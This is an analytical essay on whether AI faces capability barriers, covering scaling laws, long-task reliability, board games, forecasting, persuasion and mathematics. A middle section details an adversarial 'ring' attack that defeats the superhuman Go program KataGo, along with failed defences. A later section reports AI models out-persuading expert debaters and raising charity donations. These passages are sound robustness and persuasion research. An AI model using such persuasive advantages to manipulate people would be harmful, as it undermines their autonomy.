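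This suggests that training helped, but the comparison is weak. PWM-WROP was the only model that had trained on the programs behind the exam, so its rating may reflect familiarity with these 150 situations. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the model they built it from, so they couldn't measure how much training improved it. Each model appeared in only about 50 comparisons, and the intervals for the top four overlap. Viewers also judged how natural the movement looked and how well it matched the prompt, as well as whether objects persisted. The editing models were at a further disadvantage because they repaint the frames they receive and can't easily show what happens afterwards.

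### Robots that have to act on hidden objects

A robot fetching a hidden object must choose an action as well as predict. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which converts the camera image and a written instruction into movements. *3D-Anchored Lookahead Planning for Persistent Robotic Scene Memory via World-Model-Based MCTS* (2026) argues that these models lack object permanence because of their design, not because they are too small. If the current image is a model's only visual input, it has no record of where an object was a moment ago.

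*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tests object permanence with a simulated robot arm. Two upside-down mugs hang above a surface, with a ball under one of them. The mugs drop and hide the ball, and the robot has to lift the right one. Five control models had 1,000 trials each, and the best succeeded 0.3% of the time. None of the five has a memory, so they could find the ball only by luck. But lifting a mug at random in every trial would succeed about half the time, so the models must rarely have lifted either mug, and their scores are therefore little evidence about object permanence.

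A better comparison used a separate program to lift the mugs. The robot succeeded in 17.3% of trials when the program lifted a mug at random, and in 28.2% when Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 remembered the ball's position and pointed to a mug. If the lifting was equally reliable in both cases, a perfect memory would have doubled the random score to 34.6%, so the system with memory chose the right mug about 82% of the time. Most of its failures came from poor grasping.

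Models can have information about the past and still not use it reliably. This was true of V-JEPA 2, and also of Gemini 3.7 Flash in the tests reported in *OCC4M* (Jedlicki, Dieudonné and Yang, 2026). The paper introduces a system that keeps an explicit record of each object's position and of which objects are inside others. In 350 simulated trials, this system remembered the relevant facts 96.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for Gemini, which had the complete series of images. When the camera moved to a new position, the system with the record still completed 98% of its tasks, while Gemini almost always failed.

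Evidence from real robots is scarcer. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported 62.5% average success on four real-world tasks with an added memory, compared with 37.5% for the alternative. But the memory helped most with repeated actions, where the robot has to track its progress, rather than with finding hidden objects.

Studies of partly covered objects don't necessarily test object permanence. In *LIBERO-Occ*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed obstacles in front of objects in a standard set of simulated tasks, and the success rates of five control models fell from 88–96% to 41–57%. The obstacle usually covers part of the object from the start, so the robot has to recognise the object from the part it can see rather than remember one that has disappeared.

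### Whether this is a barrier to learning

Making V-JEPA 2's network larger didn't help in the main test, and in that respect its failure resembles a qualitative barrier. But further training did help, even on ordinary video. Xie and Alanwar trained ViT-L for another 16,000 steps on videos of people and robots handling objects, or on clips from the internet. They used the same kind of mask as in its original training, which hides part of the picture for the whole clip. The original ViT-L lost a moving ball almost immediately. The retrained versions kept it for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but still lost a stationary ball in most scenes.

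The researchers then added masks that hide part of the picture only from a certain moment on, so the network first sees what is there. They also included a few rendered containers. This version kept predicting that a hidden stationary ball was still there until the end of the test, and did the same for a ball in a box. But it usually predicted that a moving ball had stopped where it was last visible. What the network learned about hidden objects depended on which videos it saw and how the researchers masked them. V-JEPA's designers had reason to avoid such masks, because they had found that these made the training task easier and produced a network that was worse at other things.

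Xie and Alanwar could not tell which change mattered, because their retraining differed from Meta's in several ways and all the kinds of mask they tried gave similar results for a moving ball in rendered scenes. They also found that Cosmos-Predict1, an Nvidia model that predicts video one piece at a time, kept a ball in a stationary box for over two seconds but not in a moving one. Two quite different designs had trouble with an object that moves inside a container, perhaps because ordinary video seldom requires a model to predict this.

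The deficit looks more like a product of training and design than a barrier to learning. A short course of training removed it on the test scenes, and robots without a memory have no way to keep track of objects they can no longer see. Training may still produce something well short of an infant's object permanence. The container-trained predictor went on predicting a hidden ball in at least 65% of scenes for 1.6 seconds, even when later frames showed that the ball had gone. It had learned to predict that hidden objects stay put, but not when to stop predicting it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from recent preprints and rendered scenes, and Xie and Alanwar have not yet run their two-version test on real video of objects going out of sight.

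## How performance responds to more computing power

Enlarging V-JEPA 2's network did little to improve its tracking of hidden balls. Language models have gained much more from size, and developers have spent enormous sums expecting this to continue. They expect it largely because of scaling laws, which let researchers estimate how much a model will improve with more computing power before anyone pays for that power.

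### Scaling laws

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. Its error is high if it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. A typical scaling law has the form

$$L = E + \frac{A}{C^{a}}$$

Here *L* is the error and *C* is the computing power used in training. Researchers estimate *E*, *A* and *a* from the results of many training runs. *E* is the irreducible error, which remains however large the model is, because even a perfect predictor couldn't always know how a sentence will continue. The rest of *L* is the reducible error.

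Suppose *a* is 0.05. To halve the reducible error, *C*^0.05 has to double, which takes 2²⁰ times as much computing power, or about a million times. A tenfold increase in computing power lowers the reducible error by 11%, and the next tenfold increase produces a gain 11% smaller than the first. The curve resembles System B's in the invented test, but it approaches its ceiling far more slowly. That ceiling applies to predicting text, so it doesn't imply a ceiling on intelligence.

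Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early fits in 2020. Training takes more computing power if either the model or the amount of text is larger, so a developer with a fixed budget has to balance the two. According to *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026), Kaplan's results favoured larger models and less text than was usual at the time. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied larger training runs and recommended many more tokens for each parameter.

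Researchers still disagree about the details. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula, which combines model size and amount of text, generally fits worse than standard machine-learning methods. But when only the amount of text varied, power laws fitted far better than exponential curves, which would approach their ceiling sooner. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found that ordinary language models follow approximate power laws in computing power, at least over the budgets it tested.

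The estimated exponent can be badly wrong if researchers leave out *E*, as some earlier studies did. Suppose the true law is *L* = 1.7 + *C* to the power −0.15, with *C* measured in multiples of the first training run. The reducible part of the error then halves with every hundredfold increase in computing power, and the total error falls from 2.7 to about 1.83 over a millionfold increase. A researcher who assumed that *E* was zero would estimate an exponent of about 0.03 and wrongly conclude that halving the error takes tens of billions of times more computing power.

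Language itself may be part of the reason for the slow returns. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used two measurements of language to predict how error falls with more training text. They measured how quickly the link between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their predictions closely matched the results of models they trained on two collections of text. If they are right, slow returns to more text don't mean that the networks have reached a limit of their own.

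Better designs can still help, and they are more valuable when returns to computing power are poor. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis* notes that changes to a network's architecture mostly affect *A* and leave the exponent *a* unchanged. When *a* is 0.05, a design that lowers *A* by 10% has the same effect as using about eight times as much computing power.

### From single steps to long tasks

Few people use a model just to predict the next token. They want it to finish a task, which may take many steps. Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of getting each step right, its mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is then

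$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

These are the results for a 50% chance of success:

| Steps right | Gain in accuracy | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 7 |
| 99% | 9 points | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | 6,931 |

Each gain in accuracy is a tenth the size of the previous one but adds about ten times as many steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this pattern to argue that tests of short questions can make progress look slower than it is.

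They then measured how long models could keep doing a simple task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own.

Sinha and colleagues tested seven models, and all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A model with constant accuracy would fail that often only if it were about 95% accurate per turn or lower, which is well below Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the first turn. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains from size did not seem to shrink. However, each family contained only three or four sizes, so they did not fit a scaling law.

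The models became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' previous answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with no mistakes in the history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so the length of the text caused part of the decline. More mistakes in the history lowered accuracy further. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but they were also less accurate when it contained mistakes.

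Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues the pattern of its earlier mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every previous answer was wrong. The reason may be their additional training, or that the software deleted their earlier reasoning after each turn. Removing the history also helped models that did not reason.

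Because mistakes can cause further mistakes, the formula may overestimate how long a task a model can complete. It would also have overestimated Claude Opus 5.5's performance on long shell games, which was poor. But the formula can underestimate too, because a system that notices its mistakes can correct them. Sinha and colleagues' test counted an attempt as a failure after one mistake, so correcting a mistake could not improve the result.

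Tasks also fail because some steps are much harder than others. If a job has 100 easy steps, each of which a system gets right 99.9% of the time, and one hard step that it gets right 30% of the time, it will finish the job about 27% of the time. Making all the easy steps perfect would raise this only to 30%. Small gains in average accuracy let a system complete much longer tasks only if it improves at the steps that cause its failures.

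### Ord's reading of the same curves

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that scaling has produced remarkable models but argues that the returns are very poor. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers had already halved the error once by using a million times more computing power. He said that halving it again would take another million times more, and after that "probably it's game over".

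If a training run cost $100 million and prices stayed the same, a run a million times larger would cost $100 trillion, close to the annual output of the world economy. Chips are gradually getting cheaper and more plentiful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. If the largest training runs grew at the same rate, a millionfold increase would take about 15 years.

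Sinha and colleagues' formula is not enough by itself to answer Ord's argument. When mistakes are rare, the number of steps a system can complete is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps. If the error rate also fell with an exponent of 0.05 as computing power grew, a system that could complete 69 steps would need about a million times as much computing power to complete 138. Under the formula, each gain in accuracy adds more steps than the last, but each unit of computing power would do so only if the exponent were greater than 1.

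The error rate on a task may fall much faster than the error in predicting text, because many wrong predictions are harmless. For example, predicting "big" where the author wrote "large" counts as an error in predicting text but wouldn't matter in accounting work. The disagreement between Ord and Sinha therefore depends on the exponent that describes how fast task error falls, which neither has measured.

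Ord makes a similar point about test-time computation. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first full reasoning model, it showed that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily with more computing power during both training and answering. But the charts used a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies computing power by the same factor, so Ord argues that their straight lines show steeply diminishing returns. He also cites the use of the expensive preview version of o3, a later OpenAI model, on a puzzle that his ten-year-old could solve and that he thinks an online worker would solve for less than $5.

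Test-time computation can still make a large difference. Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5, which reasons before answering, managed 2,176 words, and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If their mistakes were independent, GPT-5 would get about 99.99% of steps right and Claude about 99.95%. A short test would hardly distinguish them, although GPT-5 could handle a list five times as long.

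The amount of test-time computation needed for a given result is also falling. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score on its index with about a third of the output tokens, at about 40% of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that the next version scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work for less than a third of the cost. That is the company's own comparison, but Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Ord's curves describe the gains from more computing power when the method is fixed, but developers keep changing their methods.

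### Measured progress to late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows faster progress since developers introduced reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score had since risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, about 6 points above the trend and near the top of Epoch's projected range. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch calculates the index, which may account for some of that difference.

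Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked four measures and found a speed-up in three: this index, a set of mathematics tests and the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Progress among reasoning models was two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of earlier data. Epoch warns that all three faster measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which lets developers train models on the results.

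Returns to computing power may be diminishing even if the index rises steadily, because developers have been using much more computing power each year. The index's points are also not a natural unit of ability, a difficulty Chalmers noticed with his own argument.

METR measures performance in a familiar unit, time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. The simple formula leaves out adapting to mistakes, so it doesn't account for part of the gain.

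METR (2026) later recalculated the horizons of 14 models with a revised set of tasks. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, GPT-5's was 214 and Claude Opus 4.5's was 320. Since 2024, the horizon had doubled every 89 days, a rate of about 17-fold a year. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Even so, horizons grew much faster than the supply of new chips, so better methods probably contributed a great deal, unless returns to computing power were growing.

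The measurements then reached the limit of the test. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours but warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The horizon also depends on the type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that all the original tasks involved software or research. Even within AI research, success on real work can be much lower. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing certain kinds of code.

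The fastest gains came on ARC-AGI-2, a test meant to resist memorisation. A model sees a few examples of how one grid of coloured squares turns into another, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best publicly available models scored about 3% in the spring of 2025. By December, companies were reporting scores between 31% and 54%, according to *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025). Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* gives 95% for GPT-6 Astra and 90% for Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026.

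We can't tell from these scores how much of the improvement came from a better general ability to find rules and how much from practice on similar puzzles. The next version, ARC-AGI-3, makes the model explore unfamiliar interactive environments instead. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, introduced it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's method of managing the model's context.

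### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many commentators concluded that progress in AI was stalling.

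OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On Epoch's index it scored 137.6, compared with 126.2 for the original GPT-4 two years earlier, and it was about 2 points above the trend for models without reasoning. Pre-training still brought improvements, but o1, which OpenAI had released two months before GPT-4.5, scored 142.7. Larger pre-training runs had lost their lead to another method, but any prediction that progress would stop was wrong.

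We can estimate what the new method added by comparing models that share the same origins. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from V3, and Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, only one of which reasons before answering. Moonshot released a reasoning version of Kimi K2 four months after the original. These are their scores on Epoch's index:

| Model | Answers directly | Reasons first | Gain |
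|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking | 140.6 | 146.1 | 5.5 |

Each gain roughly equals what models without reasoning had achieved in a year. The developers made these gains without a larger model, though the reasoning versions received additional training and use more computing power for each answer. Other changes may also have contributed, especially for Kimi.

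A qualitative barrier would have produced a flat stretch like System C's. Epoch's index shows no flat stretch before reasoning models arrived, so for overall ability the "wall" was at most a period of slow returns.

In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, a much larger model did almost no better than a smaller one, but written reasoning helped a great deal. When models had to answer directly, without written reasoning, none of those tested could reliably add up the values of more than six words at once. These included Gemma3-27B and Kimi K2, which has over a trillion parameters and is nearly 40 times as large. With reasoning, DeepSeek's R1 could add up over 100. This doesn't prove that direct answers must fail, because a model could in principle do the additions in parallel, and special training might have helped.

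Written reasoning also requires more computing power. Epoch notes that developers began using it within the same few months as more test-time computation (computing power used when a model answers) and more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), so the effects of the three are hard to separate. Ord argues that most of the gains from reinforcement learning come from enabling models to make good use of longer reasoning. If so, much of the improvement will require extra computation every time a model answers, unless developers also find ways to shorten the reasoning.

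In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" and said the field was returning to an age of research (The Decoder, 2025). He thought models generalise much worse than people do. He later clarified that he did not expect scaling to stall, but thought "something important" would still be missing.

The best score on Epoch's index rose from 153 to 174 over the following year, faster than the earlier trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, so it doesn't attribute the progress to scale or new methods alone.

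It is harder to judge whether something important is still missing, because Sutskever did not name a test that would settle it. The gains on the ARC tests count against the idea that models can't handle new problems. However, Zvi complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. That is one commentator's impression, and the fault could come from how OpenAI trained this particular model. A better test would give people and models the same few examples of an unfamiliar task and compare how quickly each learns it. If larger and larger models stayed just as far behind people until a new training method closed the gap, Sutskever would have been right about a barrier.

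## What happened after machines passed human level

If an unknown barrier lies just above the human level, machines should have run into it on tasks where they have already passed people. The longest record of such progress comes from board games, where every match has a clear result.

### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, the system that Zhang and colleagues borrowed to compare video models. A player rated *D* points above an opponent should score, on average,

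$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If every doubling of a program's computing power added 50 points, the faster version would score 57% against the slower one. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times the computing power, would add 500 points and bring its score to 95%. Returns would diminish without reaching a ceiling, as System A's did.

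Draws make ratings harder to interpret at the highest level. If a new program never loses to the old one, its rating is 191 points higher when it wins half the games and draws the rest, but only 7 points higher when it wins 2% and draws the rest. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, ratings among the best programs will bunch together as play approaches perfection. We could not infer from that ceiling in chess how far a chess player's general ability could go.

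Handicaps get round some of this, because a program that starts a pawn down has to overcome a disadvantage. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that when programs first beat the champions, a one-pawn handicap was enough for people to win again. The programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns. The third pawn is taking somewhat longer than the first two, but Alexander thinks it is too early to call this a plateau. The figures are rough, and Alexander admits he knows nothing about chess. If they are approximately right, the best human players were well short of perfect play, and programs kept improving for decades after passing them.

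Go programs also kept improving after they passed human level. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. A later program, KataGo, beat ELF OpenGo after 513 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). By 2022, KataGo had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days and was stronger still. It played about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players even when it chose moves without looking ahead.

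### A superhuman player's blind spot

KataGo also had a weakness that nobody seems to have exploited in its first three years of public use. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but could not see the network's internal settings.

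The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't look ahead. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained another attacker, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

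In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. It often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

The attacker was otherwise a terrible Go player, and human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help, winning over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

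Examining more positions before each move helped KataGo surprisingly little against the attacker. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions, enough to make it much stronger than any person, the attacker won 97% of games. When it examined ten million, about 2,400 times as many, the attacker still won 72%. A search that large can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to repair the fault by starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from positions that contained such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the repaired program, using a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. In one, attacker and defender took turns learning to beat each other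 over nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program that used a transformer, in case the fault came from KataGo's type of network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by the latest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on rings, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on rings, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
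| Practice on rings, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

We can't rank the defences from this table, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the defenders searched to different depths. But every defence failed, and all of these attackers used some kind of ring. Another attacker found an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

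The repairs did make attacks harder. Each defender learned to beat the attackers it had trained against. A fresh attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. They suspect it arises because these programs learn by playing against themselves, and a copy of KataGo would never try such a plan and so never punishes the mistake.

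This is the clearest known case of a superhuman system that lacks something a beginner can learn. The size and shape of the ring matter little to a person, who only has to count the empty points around it. KataGo's strength in ordinary games did not reveal the problem, and more of the usual training had not fixed it. The comparison with people is a little unfair, however. Nobody can stop a human champion from learning while playing millions of games against him to find a position he always misjudges, and a champion who lost to a strange trick would be on guard in the next game. If such a search were possible, it might reveal blind spots in people too.

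### Where people might already be near the limit

Chess could also be an exception. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines far outplay people at chess because it rewards fast calculation, which few real tasks do. They accept that AI will probably keep improving indefinitely. But they think that in many areas some error is unavoidable because events are partly random, and that people are already close to the lowest error possible.

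On this basis, they predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

For forecasting, we can write the argument down exactly. A common measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

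$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Only the second term depends on skill. If the true chance is 70% and a person says 60%, their average score is 0.22. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and score 0.21, which is hardly any better.

However, *p* depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who follows the news might give a candidate in each of two elections a 70% chance, while someone who had read every local poll would give one candidate 95% and the other 45%. The second person's average score would be about 0.15. So part of the error that looks unavoidable to one forecaster may be avoidable for another who can read more.

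### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

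The people competing against the AI were skilled and well prepared. One group had been selected through a tournament of 1,154 people. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

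| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 persuaders in the first two studies had a higher estimated effect than the AI, and coaching made no clear difference to the debaters.

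Limiting the AI to human length and speed did make a difference. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits in place, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing which claims were false.

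Per message, then, the debaters did about as well as the AI, which fits the idea that skilled people are close to some limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that speed is irrelevant to most tasks, and here it seems to have been the AI's main advantage. Davis argued that a faster machine only saves time, but in a conversation it can also say things that a slower speaker would never get to, because the other person won't wait.

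The researchers also gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

The effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the policy studies 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. A friend, or a good salesperson talking to the customer in person, might do much better.

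These results do not refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. They had already objected to an earlier experiment in which people could give away a £20 bonus, arguing that people often donate to charity voluntarily. It would be hard to test ethically whether people can be persuaded to do something truly against their interests. But the results do count against Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, at least for text conversations, because trained people were clearly not near the limit of what a persuader could achieve.

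### Forecasting

Metaculus runs online contests in which people and programs give probabilities for future events. Metaculus (2026) announced in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of every AI system, and projected that machines would pass them by the middle of 2027.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won a forecasting contest's seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from four companies that had raised over $15 million between them.

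A cup has only about fifty questions, so with that many entrants the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Three places in the top five are better evidence than one win, although they would mean less if bots made up most of the field. The world's best forecasters don't necessarily take part. The questions also covered only four months, and some institutions need forecasts years ahead.

A larger comparison had produced a similar result in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The results were more consistent with equal accuracy than with the AI systems being ahead.

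Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. Some of the questions came with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. A program that just copied the price would do as well as the market without forecasting anything. *The Copier Line* points out that the human scores were also out of date, since they all came from one round in July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

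By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* judged that AI equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions. It probably still does worse on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with an AI company no longer doubted, as he had a year earlier, that machines could compete. He called the tournament wins "exhibition results", but thought AI had an enormous advantage because it could do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, his company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Speed seems to matter here as well, because a forecaster who can read more faces less unavoidable error.

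We don't yet know how far machines can surpass the best people. The economist-style case for a low ceiling rests on a 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. Alexander replies that sports leagues try to keep matches unpredictable, for example with salary caps. He adds that good forecasters have already removed about three times as much uncertainty from Metaculus's questions as the markets did from sports.

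He tried to estimate the limit of forecasting on a scale where professional superforecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. If machines improve on people by as much as markets improved on simple models, they will stop at about 56. If people are as far from the limit in forecasting as he thinks they were in chess, machines could reach 85. When a good market gives a 50% chance to an event that does go on to happen, a machine scoring 56 would assign it 54% on average, and one scoring 85 would assign it 62%. Even the better machine would therefore be wrong about a great deal. He calls some of these numbers guesswork, and the chess comparison is especially loose.

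*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting, because matching people's accuracy doesn't mean meaningfully outperforming them, and Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking especially of teams with tools. They don't appear to have responded directly to the 2026 results. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they stress that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so better technical design can't remove them.

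A plateau in forecasting would support that point without implying a general limit on intelligence. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* predicts that AI will become far better than people at most things, but not at forecasting. Weather prediction may have a similar limit, set by the atmosphere rather than the forecaster.

### Mathematics

Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on chance, so mathematics has no unavoidable error of this kind. Progress there has been fast. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) traces it through the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal standard. Experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, Google's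 Gemini Deep Think read the problems in English and scored 35 within the students' time limit, enough for gold. The problems were new both times, so neither result came from memorised answers.

The Olympiad can't show much more than this, because the maximum score is 42 and its setters already know how to solve every problem. Unsolved problems are a better test of ability above human level, since solving even one means doing something no person is known to have done. Epoch AI gave a system a fixed budget to work on 68 unsolved problems from the collection of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and the system solved two.

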